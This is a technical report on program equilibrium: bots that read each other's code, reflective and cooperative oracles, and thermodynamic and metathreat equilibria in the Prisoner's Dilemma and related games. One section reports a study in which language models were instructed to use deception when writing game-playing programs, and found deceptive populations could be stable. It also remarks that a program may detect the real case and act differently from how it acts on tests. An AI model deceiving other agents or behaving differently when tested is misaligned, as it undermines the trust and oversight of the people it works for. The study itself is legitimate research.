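DupocBot's search is limited, so the proof must also be short enough to find. Duclaux and colleagues show that it is, once the limit is large enough, though their argument doesn't give the size of that limit. They checked the result in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify.

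A pair of DupocBots is also an equilibrium. The proof system proves only true statements, so DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. No opponent can therefore get 4, so the most any program can get against DupocBot is 3.

The same logic can make defection self-fulfilling. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. If the words "cooperate" and "defect" change places throughout the argument above, it shows that two CupodBots defect against each other. This pair is not an equilibrium, because a player who switched to unconditional cooperation would get 3 instead of 1. With the payoffs used here and a large search limit, the programs do as follows:

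| Player 1 / player 2 | Always cooperate | Always defect | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Always defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| DupocBot | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 4, 0 |
| CupodBot | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |

The outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their proof system. In that system, swapping the two actions throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns each program into the other, so they must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates.

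This result also shows why using proofs doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The programs don't refer to payoffs, so the theorem holds for any two actions. Suppose each of the two friends choosing between pubs submits the program "go to my favourite pub unless there is a proof that my friend is going to his; in that case, join him". These programs are DupocBot and CupodBot with the actions renamed, so each friend goes to his own favourite pub and they don't meet.

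The Stag Hunt and Chicken are easier because both players can agree on which outcome to aim for. Two copies of "hunt hare unless there is a proof that the other hunts stag" both hunt stag, and two copies of "go straight unless there is a proof that the other swerves" both swerve. Both pairs are equilibria, but the programmers chose the good outcome when they wrote the programs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every pure Nash equilibrium of the base game is still an equilibrium when players submit programs, so two programs that always hunt hare are also in equilibrium.

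Proofs remove the dependence on exact wording, but they make cooperation depend on what a program can prove. Cooper and colleagues note that if the other program is a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output.

Even with simple programs, it can be hard for one to prove that another's search will fail. DupocBot, like NicerBot, cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the other program defects against an unconditional defector. If the other program is also a PrudentBot, this proof must show that a search of a given length finds nothing, and nobody knows whether the proof fits within that same length. Two PrudentBots cooperate if it does and defect otherwise.

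### Cooperating after a simulation

A program can run the other program instead of proving what it will do. If both programs always do this, neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this problem with a program called εGroundedFairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately, which ends the chain of simulations. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result.

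When two copies meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. With ε at 1 per cent, the chain contains 99 simulations on average. The chain ends with probability 1. The last program in it cooperates and every earlier program copies that choice, so both players always cooperate.

εGroundedFairBot thus responds to its opponent's cooperation rate exactly as NicerBot does, and two copies are in equilibrium for the same reason. The program responds only to behaviour, so it treats differently written programs alike if they behave alike. It even cooperates fully with a version that uses a different ε. Cooper and colleagues add that it is easy to implement and works against programs that are hard to interpret. But it too cooperates with a rock.

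A similar program can, with probability ε, hunt stag outright in the Stag Hunt or swerve outright in Chicken, and otherwise copy. With ε at 1 per cent, two copies of the program are in equilibrium and reach the best symmetric outcome in both games. But the opening action the programmer chooses determines the result. If each of the two friends' programs starts from its owner's favourite pub, whichever program ends a chain of simulations decides the pub. The two programs run separate chains, so the friends meet only about half the time.

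Oesterheld also turns other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single game. These programs can respond only to the last simulated action, which limits the equilibria they can sustain. With three players, the simulations may never end, because if each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts almost two more on average.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many imaginary rounds have already taken place. Each program then simulates every program in each earlier round and chooses its action based on that history. The number of remaining rounds falls with every simulation, so the process ends.

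Simulation-based programs with shared random numbers can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their threat point. Extending the method therefore brings back the folk theorem, including its inefficient equilibria. Without shared random numbers, no simulation-based program can achieve this whole range, and it is an open question which equilibria remain possible.

### Which programs spread

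Competition between programs might select a good equilibrium even if best responses don't. Duclaux and colleagues took eight programs, including the four in the table above, and worked out how each pair would play. The figures below add one unit to their payoffs to match those used here, which doesn't change any best response. The equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, players always cooperate and get 3. In the second, they always defect and get 1. The third is a single mixed equilibrium in which both cooperate 11 times in 18 and the expected payoff is 2.5. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, players choose DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9.

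They then simulated populations in which programs spread if they earn more than average. From random starting mixtures, every population reached full cooperation. In some, only DupocBot survived, while in most it survived alongside unconditional cooperators and a simple reciprocator. The outcomes of two pairings depend on the same kind of open question about proof lengths that affects PrudentBot. When the team assumed the opposite answer, 95.9 per cent of populations still reached full cooperation.

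This evidence is encouraging, but it depends on the choice of those eight programs. All of them choose definite actions, so none is a p-cliquebot. A few newcomers of any other kind would die out in a population of p-cliquebots, because they would earn about 1 while the p-cliquebots earned about 1 + 2p.

The team also varied how much each program could learn about the other. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that a signal removes. A program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to facing a program with which it would cooperate. With a threshold of 80 per cent, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required certainty, cooperation was possible only with full transparency.

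The kind of information a program receives about the other matters, as well as the amount. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always make his program act differently without changing what the other program sees, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. This result makes precise Robinson's objection to Howard that a visible policy sustains cooperation only if a player can't secretly depart from it. Testing a program on sample cases is not enough if the program can detect the real case and act differently in it.

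### Programs written by language models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) examined whether language models can play such games. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84 per cent when all names in the code were scrambled.

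Kimi K2, an open-weight model, then wrote programs that could read each other. The programs played ten rounds of a base game, then each player saw the other's code and wrote a new program. Every pairing had ten runs, and each run repeated this process ten times. The players had one of three instructions: maximise your payoff, do so without deception or exploitation, or use deception where it helps. The base games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can gain one point by taking a coin that makes the other player lose two.

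The programs examined each other's code most in the first round of writing and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of "copy the other's last action". The base game was repeated, so reciprocity could support cooperation without code reading. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that program equilibrium was responsible for the cooperation.

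Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to calculate which type of player would spread in a population. In the Coin Game, plain payoff maximisers took over whatever the starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative players and a population of deceptive ones were both stable, so which type won depended on the starting mixture.

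## Small errors as a way to remove bad equilibria

Mutual defection is an equilibrium of every response game described so far, but small errors can destabilize it more easily than they can mutual defection between actions. A player facing a permanent defector can become willing to reward cooperation without lowering its own payoff, because the opponent never cooperates. If small errors let enough players drift this way, cooperating becomes more rewarding than defecting, and players stop defecting. Whether this happens depends on what kind of errors players make.

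### Thermodynamic equilibrium

Kosoy models errors with the thermodynamic equilibrium, in which each player chooses strategy a with probability

μ(a) = exp(U(a)/T) / Z,

where U(a) is the expected payoff of a against the other player's probabilities, T is the temperature and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the log-linear rule with β = 1/T, except that both players' probabilities must now be responses to each other. Each player in effect maximises expected payoff plus T times the entropy of their own choice, a measure of how random it is. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, had already studied the same concept under the name logit equilibrium and fitted it to experimental data.

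When players choose actions, errors alone don't sustain cooperation in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Defection yields one unit more whatever the other player does, so at temperature T each player cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(1/T)), which is 27 per cent at T = 1 and 0.7 per cent at T = 0.2.

A zero-temperature equilibrium is a limit of thermodynamic equilibria as T shrinks to zero. McKelvey and Palfrey show that such limits are Nash equilibria. They also show that the logit rule selects a single equilibrium in almost every game. To find it, one starts at a very high temperature, where all actions are equally likely, and gradually lowers the temperature. In the Stag Hunt, this leads to hare. Kosoy's definition allows any sequence of equilibria whose temperatures fall to zero, so it keeps both stag and hare.

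Game theorists have older ways of testing equilibria against mistakes. In a trembling-hand equilibrium, each player's strategy remains a best response when the others make some suitably chosen rare mistakes. This test is too weak to remove mutual defection between response functions. If the most common mistake is to cooperate unconditionally, always defecting is still the best response, since conditional cooperation gains nothing against someone who would cooperate anyway. A proper equilibrium also requires that mistakes that reduce a player's payoff more be far rarer than those that reduce it less, however small the difference. When the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked whether thermodynamic equilibria differ from proper ones, Kosoy thought it plausible that they coincide at zero temperature.

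Small errors don't always remove bad equilibria. Suppose player 1 can stay out of a market and get 1, or enter it. If he enters, player 2 can accommodate him, which gives him 1.5, or fight, which gives him 0 and lowers player 2's payoff by one unit. If player 2 plans to fight half the time, entering gives player 1 an average of 0.75, so at a temperature T of 0.025 he enters about once in 22,000 games. Planning to fight therefore lowers player 2's average payoff by far less than T, so player 2 keeps choosing it nearly half the time. As T falls, this loss shrinks much faster than T does, and the limit is an equilibrium in which player 1 stays out and player 2 would fight half the time.

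That equilibrium is neither proper nor trembling-hand, because any chance of entry, however small, makes accommodating strictly better. Kosoy states without proof that every zero-temperature equilibrium is a trembling-hand equilibrium, but this game is a counterexample. The game also counts against Kosoy's belief that these equilibria are subgame perfect, meaning that players act optimally even at points the game never reaches.

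The example changes the explanation of why defection is fragile. Kosoy's explanation relies on rules that gain an advantage from the other player's occasional mistakes, but at zero temperature those mistakes may be too rare for the advantage to count. Defection is instead fragile because all the equally good rules receive equal weight, including the many that would reward cooperation.

### The metathreat hierarchy

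The result of equal weighting depends on which response functions are available. When players can submit any program, p-cliquebots sustain inefficient equilibria by punishing every program unlike themselves. Kosoy's metathreat hierarchy, developed in discussions with Scott Garrabrant, limits the available response functions so that such threats cannot continue forever.

Level 0 is the base game. At level 1, a player's strategy is a rule that maps the other player's action and the results of m coin flips to an action. At level 2, a strategy maps the other player's level-1 rule and the results of m coin flips to a level-1 rule, and so on. Every rule must have a fallback, which is a strategy one level down that the rule has some chance of selecting no matter what the other player does.

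Two rules at the same level define a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state. The state is a pair of strategies one level down, and at each step each player responds to the other's last choice. From any state, both players choose their fallbacks at the next step with probability at least 1/4^m. The influence of the starting state therefore fades, and the chain has exactly one stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time spent in each state. The players' payoffs are the averages under that distribution.

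At level 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, these are the rules analysed earlier, which cooperate with probability x after cooperation and y after defection. With one coin flip, suppose player 1 uses x = 1 and y = 1/2, and player 2 uses x = 1/2 and y = 0. In the long run, player 1 cooperates two thirds of the time and gets 4/3, while player 2 cooperates one third of the time and gets 8/3. The fallback requirement excludes the exact copier, which never cooperates after defection and never defects after cooperation. This was the one rule whose payoff against itself was undefined, and its nearest substitute is NicerBot with ε = 2^(−m).

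A level-k metathreat equilibrium is the base-game outcome of a zero-temperature equilibrium at level k, in the limit of many coin flips. *Confusions re* notes that sampling from a stationary distribution can correlate the players' strategies, as if they had seen the same random signal. The number of rules grows very quickly with each level. With a single coin flip, the Prisoner's Dilemma has 14 rules at level 1 and about 1.5 × 10²¹ at level 2.

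| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every finite game has a thermodynamic equilibrium at every temperature and at zero temperature | proved, from Brouwer's theorem and a limit argument |
| Two metathreat rules have one stationary distribution | follows from standard results on Markov chains |
| Every finite game has a metathreat equilibrium at every level | proved |
| Every zero-temperature equilibrium is a trembling-hand equilibrium | stated without proof; false in the market game |
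| Mutual cooperation is the only level-1 metathreat equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma | believed |
| At high levels, metathreat equilibria are Pareto-optimal | open question |
| The set of metathreat equilibria stops changing at high levels | open question |

### Does defection unravel at level 1?

The following check of Kosoy's belief about the Prisoner's Dilemma is original to this report. It uses the earlier result that a player does better by cooperating when the other player's responsiveness, x − y, is above 1/3.

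With ten coin flips there are 1,024 possible sequences of results, and a rule must say what to do after each of them. If both players always answer defection with defection, then y = 0, nobody cooperates, and every such rule earns 1. If mutual defection is stable, rules with y above zero earn less, and their probability falls so fast as the temperature falls that they don't favour any y = 0 rule over another. The rules with y = 0 therefore get equal weight in the limit. Picking one of them at random amounts to tossing a coin for each of the 1,024 sequences to decide whether the rule rewards cooperation after it. More than 99 per cent of these rules have an x between 0.45 and 0.55.

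The average player would then have a responsiveness of about 1/2. Each unit a player gave up by cooperating would bring back about 1.5, so defecting would not be a best response and mutual defection could not be the equilibrium. Kosoy's belief therefore passes the check with these payoffs. Allowing for mistakes that die out more slowly does not change the answer, because the mistakes that lose the least payoff come from players who nearly copy, and those mistakes favour rules that reward cooperation.

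The result does not hold in every Prisoner's Dilemma. The threshold is what a player gives up by cooperating divided by what the other player gains, so an average of 1/2 is enough only if the gain is more than twice the loss. Suppose a player gives up 1 by cooperating and the other gains 1.5, so that each player gets 1.5 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection. Each unit given up then returns only 0.75, and with enough coin flips mutual defection survives, so mutual cooperation is not the unique level-1 equilibrium.

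Kosoy recognised that the size of the payoffs matters, but for a different reason. If mutual cooperation gives each player less than the average of what a lone cooperator and a lone defector get, two near-copiers would both want to cooperate less. This happens in the earlier example where a lone defector gets 10, but not in the example with a benefit of 1.5, where defection survives anyway.

Whether defection survives in the less favourable dilemmas also depends on how one counts the rules, a modelling choice with no obvious justification in how players reason. Kosoy's definition counts every function of the coin flips separately, so nearly all rules sit close to 1/2. If each possible value of x counted once instead, the values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A player using NicerBot would then gain even with a benefit of 1.5, because most of its cooperation would go to the opponents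 that reward it most. With ten coin flips the gain is only about 0.0016, but at zero temperature any fixed gain is decisive.

The same averaging affects cooperation. Kosoy expected the equilibrium rules to cooperate after cooperation and to forgive a defection only with probability 2^(−m). But between players who always cooperate, rules earn 3 whatever positive value y takes, so they all get equal weight. The average rule therefore forgives about half of all defections, far more than Kosoy predicted. Its responsiveness is still 1/2, so mutual cooperation is stable with the usual payoffs. With a benefit of 1.5, the players would forgive too much, and cooperation could last only if mistakes stayed common enough to favour stricter rules.

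This rules out mutual defection when the benefit is more than twice the cost, but it doesn't prove that the equilibrium is unique. Other equilibria might mix rules that cooperate to different degrees.

### The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma

In the discussion under Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Kosoy doubted that we should expect good agents to reach Pareto-optimal outcomes, and thought that converging to a Nash equilibrium, or a refinement such as a proper equilibrium, was a more reasonable aim. Abram Demski replied that an algorithm could at least reach Pareto-optimal outcomes with others who use the same algorithm. Kosoy asked how similar the others would have to be and what they would have to give up elsewhere to cooperate this way, but moved towards Demski's view after seeing that the metathreat idea also works in repeated games.

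Kosoy claims that in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma where a strategy can depend only on the other player's last action, mutual cooperation becomes the only thermodynamic equilibrium as players come to value later rounds almost as much as the present one. Kosoy was "rather confident" that a more rigorous version of this claim would be a theorem, but did not prove it.

Kosoy returned to the idea in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which specifies the strategies. Each consists of an opening action, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection, so there are eight. Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation and then copies the opponent's previous action. Against a permanent defector it loses one unit in the first round and nothing afterwards, so the loss barely matters to very patient players. The temperature must be high enough for players to overlook that loss but low enough for them to notice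 larger ones.

The claim that defection unravels can be verified with the payoffs used here. Four of the eight strategies answer defection with defection, so each earns about 1 per round against a permanent defector. Two of these copy the opponent's previous move, and the other two defect from the second round on. If both players use the four equally often, a permanent defector still earns 1. Tit-for-tat earns 1 against each of the two defecting strategies, 3 against itself and 2 against the copier that opens with defection, for an average of 1.75. At a temperature of 0.05, players would choose tit-for-tat about three million times as often as permanent defection.

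This argument works whenever mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. Even with a benefit of only 1.5, tit-for-tat averages 1.19, compared with 1 for permanent defection, because it stops cooperating with anyone who doesn't reciprocate. But in the metathreat game with many coin flips, nearly all the untested rules cooperate at the same moderate level, so few of them are good reciprocators.

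The cooperative equilibrium is more complicated than the pair of tit-for-tat players that *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls an approximate logit equilibrium. Unconditional cooperation does exactly as well against tit-for-tat as tit-for-tat does, so players facing tit-for-tat choose the two equally often. If there are too many unconditional cooperators, a player does better by doing the opposite of whatever the other player did last. At a temperature of 0.05, tit-for-tat has an equilibrium share of about 58 per cent, unconditional cooperators 40 per cent and these contrarians just under 3 per cent. The contrarians do worse against tit-for-tat than against unconditional cooperators, and their presence keeps tit-for-tat common. As the temperature falls, their share goes to zero, tit-for-tat's approaches one half, and the players cooperate almost all the time, so the conclusion that cooperation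 survives is right.

### The conjecture about finite-state strategies

Kosoy's broader conjecture covers other repeated games and perhaps stochastic games, in which players' actions also change their situation. Players choose finite-state machines, which are strategies with a fixed amount of memory. Every logit equilibrium should approach Pareto optimality if the machines have enough states, the players are patient and the temperature is low. In 2019 Kosoy suggested also requiring that machines can always return to earlier behaviour, which excludes strategies that defect forever after one offence. The conjecture was still unproved in 2023.

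Taken literally, the claim that small errors remove bad equilibria fails in a game with no conflict of interest. The counterexample is original to this report. Two people repeatedly choose between places A and B and get 1 each if they meet, and 0 otherwise. Every deterministic machine has a mirror image that swaps A and B throughout. Applying Brouwer's theorem only to profiles in which both players use each machine as often as its mirror image shows that such an equilibrium exists at every temperature. When a machine is paired with its mirror image, their first choices differ. Each then receives the reverse of the other's input, so their choices differ in every later round too. With K machines available, this pairing occurs with probability at least 1/K. Since K is fixed, lowering the temperature or making the players more patient does not remove the loss.

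With the eight one-step strategies, the players in such an equilibrium meet at most three quarters of the time in the limit. The loss might vanish as the number of states grows, and the argument does not apply to machines that can toss coins while playing. The equilibrium is also unstable, because if both players lean slightly towards A, always going to A does better than always going to B and the lean grows. The conjecture could still be true for stable equilibria.

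A more serious limit is that the conjecture treats an error as the choice of a whole strategy. Suppose instead that players can err at each decision. A player facing a permanent defector will occasionally see the other cooperate by mistake. Rewarding the mistake lowers the player's payoff by one unit immediately and changes nothing later, so a player who evaluates that decision separately will defect. Errors now test this response, and mutual defection survives however patient the players are.

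*Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013) studies errors of this kind in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with strategies that depend on both players' last actions. It looks for cooperative equilibria that are limits of logit equilibria and also withstand players forgetting what happened in the last round. These exist only if the discount factor, the weight a player gives the next round relative to the current one, is high enough. With the payoffs used here, the threshold is 1/2, compared with 1/3 for ordinary cooperative equilibria. In these equilibria, players usually cooperate after mutual cooperation and rarely do so after mutual defection. If only one player defected, both choose at random, with the same probability of cooperating whoever defected.

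Breitmoser compared this prediction with about 37,000 decisions by 748 people in four experiments. On average, they cooperated about 90 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, 30 per cent after one player had defected and 10 per cent after both had. First-round cooperation reached about 50 per cent almost exactly where the discount factor crossed his threshold. Permanent defection was common at lower discount factors. These results support the idea that robustness to errors helps predict when people cooperate, but not that errors eliminate defection.

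Players may also misread each other's actions. Romero (2011), in *Finite Automata in Undiscounted Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, finds that such errors leave fewer equilibrium outcomes when strategies are finite-state machines. With two states, essentially the only cooperative equilibrium in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last action after a good result and changes it after a bad one, and can restore cooperation after a misreading. But permanent defection by both players remains an equilibrium, because permanent defectors ignore what they see.

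### Secret handshakes and neutral drift

Evolutionary biologists and economists reached a similar idea by different reasoning. In *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (1990), the economist Arthur Robson imagined a mutant that carries a costless signal and recognises it in others. In a population of hare hunters, the mutant hunts stag with other signallers and hare with everyone else. It earns 2 against hare hunters, the same as they earn against each other, and 4 against other signallers. If a share p of the population carries the signal, signallers earn 2 + 2p on average, so they spread. Robson called the signal a secret handshake.

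The handshake works because the hare hunters' response to the signal had never mattered. A population can stay at a bad equilibrium only until someone finds a way to try the better one without first accepting a lower payoff. Thermodynamic equilibrium allows this by giving unused responses equal weight, whereas the handshake needs only a few mutants who meet each other.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a handshake brings only temporary cooperation. Signallers who cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else average 1 + 2p, where p is their share of the population, while the others average 1. But once most players use the signal, a cheat who displays it and defects gets 4 against an honest signaller, while honest signallers get 3 from each other. The cheats take over, and the population returns to mutual defection until someone starts using a new signal. CliqueBot avoids this problem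 because its signal is its whole program, which a cheat cannot copy without also copying its behaviour.

Neutral drift, the random rise and fall of strategies that do equally well, can also remove bad equilibria in repeated games. Consider a population of permanent defectors who value the next round at 99 per cent of the current one. A strategy that defects first and then copies its opponent's last move behaves exactly like them, so its numbers can grow by chance. Tit-for-tat loses 0.01 per round on average against a permanent defector but gains 0.99 against such a copier, so it begins to spread once copiers make up just over 1 per cent of the population. Biologists use a related argument to explain why evolution might favour efficient equilibria in repeated games. An equilibrium strategy that only ties with a mutant must do better against that mutant than the mutant does against itself,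 and inefficient strategies often fail this test.

Drift does not favor efficient equilibria, however, and can undermine cooperation as well as defection. A handshake also fails if every available signal is already in use. Suppose hare hunters send one of two signals at random. A mutant that hunts stag with those who send the first signal, and hare with everyone else, gets nothing in half of its encounters and averages 1 instead of 2. Such a mutant can succeed only after one of the signals happens to fall out of use. In a large population that can take a very long time, since selection does not favor either signal.

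Populations may also fail to settle on a stable mix of strategies. Ochea (2012), in *Evolution of Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Play under Logit Dynamics*, let unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and tit-for-tat players compete with more forgiving strategies, using the same logit rule for revising choices. The strategies displaced one another in rock-paper-scissors patterns. An efficient thermodynamic equilibrium may therefore exist even if players who revise their strategies this way do not end up there.

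## Procedures that pick a Pareto-optimal fixed point

Small errors remove only some bad equilibria. A more direct approach is to add a procedure that chooses a good fixed point when the players' response functions have several. The most developed version of this approach builds on a device that lets players predict each other.

### Predicting a player who predicts you

Suppose the two players in Matching Pennies are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has read the other's code. They can't both predict each other correctly, because whichever was about to lose would show the other side. If each program runs the other to see what it does, neither finishes. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid both problems with an idealised device that any program can consult. A program names another program M, which always ends by outputting 0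 or 1, and asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability above some number p. M may consult the same device. A reflective oracle answers as follows:

1. If M outputs 1 with a probability above p, the answer is yes.
2. If M outputs 1 with a probability below p, the answer is no.
3. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of a yes.

The third rule resolves paradoxes. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the third rule allows a random answer in that case. Fallenstein and colleagues use an extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions to prove that some oracle satisfies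 the rules for all such queries at once.

A player who wants to maximise his expected payoff needs to ask only one question. Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and call his two actions 0 and 1. He writes a test program that works out what each action would bring and outputs 1 with probability

(1 + payoff from action 1 − payoff from action 0) / 2.

This is above one half exactly when action 1 is better, so he asks the oracle whether it is above one half and acts on the answer. To work out the payoffs, the test program has to run the other player's program. That program also makes only one oracle query and acts on the answer, so no further programs have to be run.

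In the Prisoner's Dilemma, dividing the payoffs by 4 puts them on the right scale. Cooperating then lowers a player's payoff by 1/4 whatever the other player does, so the test program for cooperation outputs 1 with probability 3/8. The oracle must therefore return "no", and both players defect. They defect even if their programs are identical, because they use the unilateral counterfactual, in which the test program changes only one player's action and leaves the other's program unchanged.

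The Stag Hunt leaves the oracle a choice. If the other hunter hunts stag with probability q, the test program for stag outputs 1 with probability (2 + 3q)/8. Both hunters ask whether this is above one half, and three sets of answers are consistent with the rules:

| Chance that the oracle says yes to each hunter | Probability that the test program outputs 1 | What the hunters do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/8 | both hunt stag |
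| 0 | 1/4 | both hunt hare |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | each hunts stag with probability 2/3 |

These are the game's three equilibria. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that maximisers who share a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that makes them play it. Choosing the oracle therefore means choosing the equilibrium.

The correspondence also works in the other direction. Fallenstein and colleagues start with a finite set of queries about programs, where each program can make only a limited number of queries, all from that set. They turn these into an ordinary game with one player for each query. That player's probability of choosing 1 becomes the oracle's probability of answering yes. Extra players copy this probability so that a program can repeat a query and get independent answers, and a variant of Matching Pennies keeps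 the copies accurate. Any method of finding Nash equilibria will then find a reflective oracle for those queries, but the construction doesn't favour good equilibria over bad ones.

A shared oracle removes, by assumption, the hunters' uncertainty about what the other will do. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that a reflective oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about each other. That works only if all players consult the same oracle. If one hunter consulted the oracle in the first row of the table and the other consulted the one in the second, one would hunt stag and get 0, and the other would hunt hare and get 3. Each oracle's answers would be correct for programs that consult it but wrong about the other hunter.

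### Choosing the oracle

Since a reflective oracle has to be chosen somehow, Garrabrant (2017) proposes choosing one whose outcome is, roughly, Pareto-optimal for the programs involved. The proposal appears in *Cooperative Oracles*, a series of forum posts based on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. A cooperative oracle must still give true answers, and each program still runs its code as written. Optimality is used only to choose among consistent sets of answers.

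How much picking a Pareto-optimal fixed point achieves depends on the players' response functions. A commenter on the forum post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* suggests a modest version in which the players are ordinary maximisers. They still play a Nash equilibrium, but one that is Pareto-optimal, or nearly so, among the Nash equilibria. That is enough for the Stag Hunt and for games of identical interest, where the best outcome is itself an equilibrium.

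A cooperative oracle also helps the two friends choosing between pubs. It rules out their mixed equilibrium, which is worse for both of them than meeting at either pub, so they meet. Unlike the proof-searching programs, the shared oracle coordinates the friends, although the choice of pub is arbitrary.

The modest version doesn't change the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one equilibrium. It also helps little in Chicken, where none of the three equilibria Pareto-dominates another. The oracle may therefore select the mixed equilibrium, in which each driver gets 2, although each would get 3 if both swerved.

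Players can reach mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if they stop choosing best responses to each other's actions. In Garrabrant's example, two players each match the other's probability of cooperating. Any shared probability from 0 to 1 is a fixed point, and a cooperative oracle picks 1.

| What both players do | Game | With any reflective oracle | With a cooperative oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
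| maximise their payoff | Stag Hunt | any of three equilibria | both hunt stag |
| maximise their payoff | Chicken | any of three equilibria | any of three equilibria |
| maximise their payoff | Prisoner's Dilemma | both defect | both defect |
| match the other's cooperation rate | Prisoner's Dilemma | any shared rate | both cooperate |
| play NicerBot | Prisoner's Dilemma | both cooperate | both cooperate |

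Another participant in the discussion under *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* lost interest in the approach for this reason. He argued that to get anything better than mutual defection, the oracle needs a "will of its own" that pulls the players towards good outcomes, which makes it one more solution imposed from above. This is too strong, because two NicerBots cooperate under every reflective oracle, as the last row of the table shows, though a permanent defector can exploit them a little. Cooperative oracles grew out of a search for a player that would cooperate with itself under every oracle and never be exploited, even slightly. The objection does apply to exact matching, which is never exploited but needs an outside choice of oracle, without which two matching players might do anything.

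### Fair sets

The second post in *Cooperative Oracles* extends the idea from matching to bargaining in general. It formalises a suggestion by Eliezer Yudkowsky about how to cooperate with people who have a different idea of fairness without letting them exploit you. Each player names a fair set, which contains the outcomes in which he does not feel exploited. It can include outcomes in which he exploits others. The procedure then picks an outcome that is Pareto-optimal among those in everyone's fair set.

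A player's fair set must consist of the points at which some response function satisfying the conditions of Kakutani's theorem leaves the player's own behaviour unchanged. In particular, whatever the others do, the player must have at least one response that he considers fair. A player who would feel exploited in every outcome where the other player defects therefore has no valid fair set.

Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that at least one outcome is fair to everyone. We can find a Pareto-optimal one by selecting the mutually fair outcomes that are best for player 1, then those among them that are best for player 2, and so on. This shows that an optimum exists, but it would be a poor way to choose one because it puts player 1's preferences first. The post leaves open how to choose among several optima.

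Three examples from the post, converted to the payoffs used here, illustrate how fair sets work in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the first, each player feels exploited if the other gets more than he does. Each therefore accepts any outcome in which he cooperates no more often than the other. The outcomes both players accept are those with equal cooperation rates, and full cooperation is the best of these for both.

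In the second, each player thinks that he should cooperate 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give him 3.1 and the other 2.7. He also wants the other player to have a reason to agree. So for every unit by which he falls short of 3.1, he insists that the other get at least a tenth of a unit less than 2.7. If both make this demand, the best mutually fair outcome gives each player a payoff u that satisfies

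u = 2.7 − 0.1(3.1 − u),

which is about 2.66. Both cooperate about 83 per cent of the time. The two incompatible demands cost each player 0.34 compared with full cooperation, which is much less than a breakdown would cost. A player who accepted the other's terms would get 2.7, so he has a slight reason to give way.

In the third example, player 2 considers an outcome fair only if he cooperates, and player 1 has the same fair set as in the first. Player 2 always cooperates, and player 1 may do anything. Every such outcome is Pareto-optimal, so player 1 gets between 3 and 4 and player 2 between 0 and 3, depending on an arbitrary choice.

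The first pair of fair sets is an equilibrium of the response game. Player 2 refuses to cooperate more often than player 1, so no fair set that player 1 could name would get him more than 3. But in another equilibrium, each player considers an outcome fair only if he himself defects. Mutual defection is then the only outcome both consider fair, and neither player can do better by naming a different set. A cooperative oracle chooses the best fixed point of the players' response functions but not the functions themselves, so the problem of multiple equilibria recurs in the choice of response functions.

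### Bystanders

Pareto optimality depends on whose payoffs are counted, and including one more person can make it useless as a standard. Suppose a jailer has no decisions to make, but his payoff is the negative of the sum of the two prisoners' payoffs. Anything that helps one prisoner without hurting the other then hurts the jailer. Every outcome is therefore Pareto-optimal for the three of them, and an oracle that takes all three into account may select mutual defection. Garrabrant points out that this problem is unavoidable if the oracle has to take every possible program into account, because for each program with a given payoff function there is another with the opposite one.

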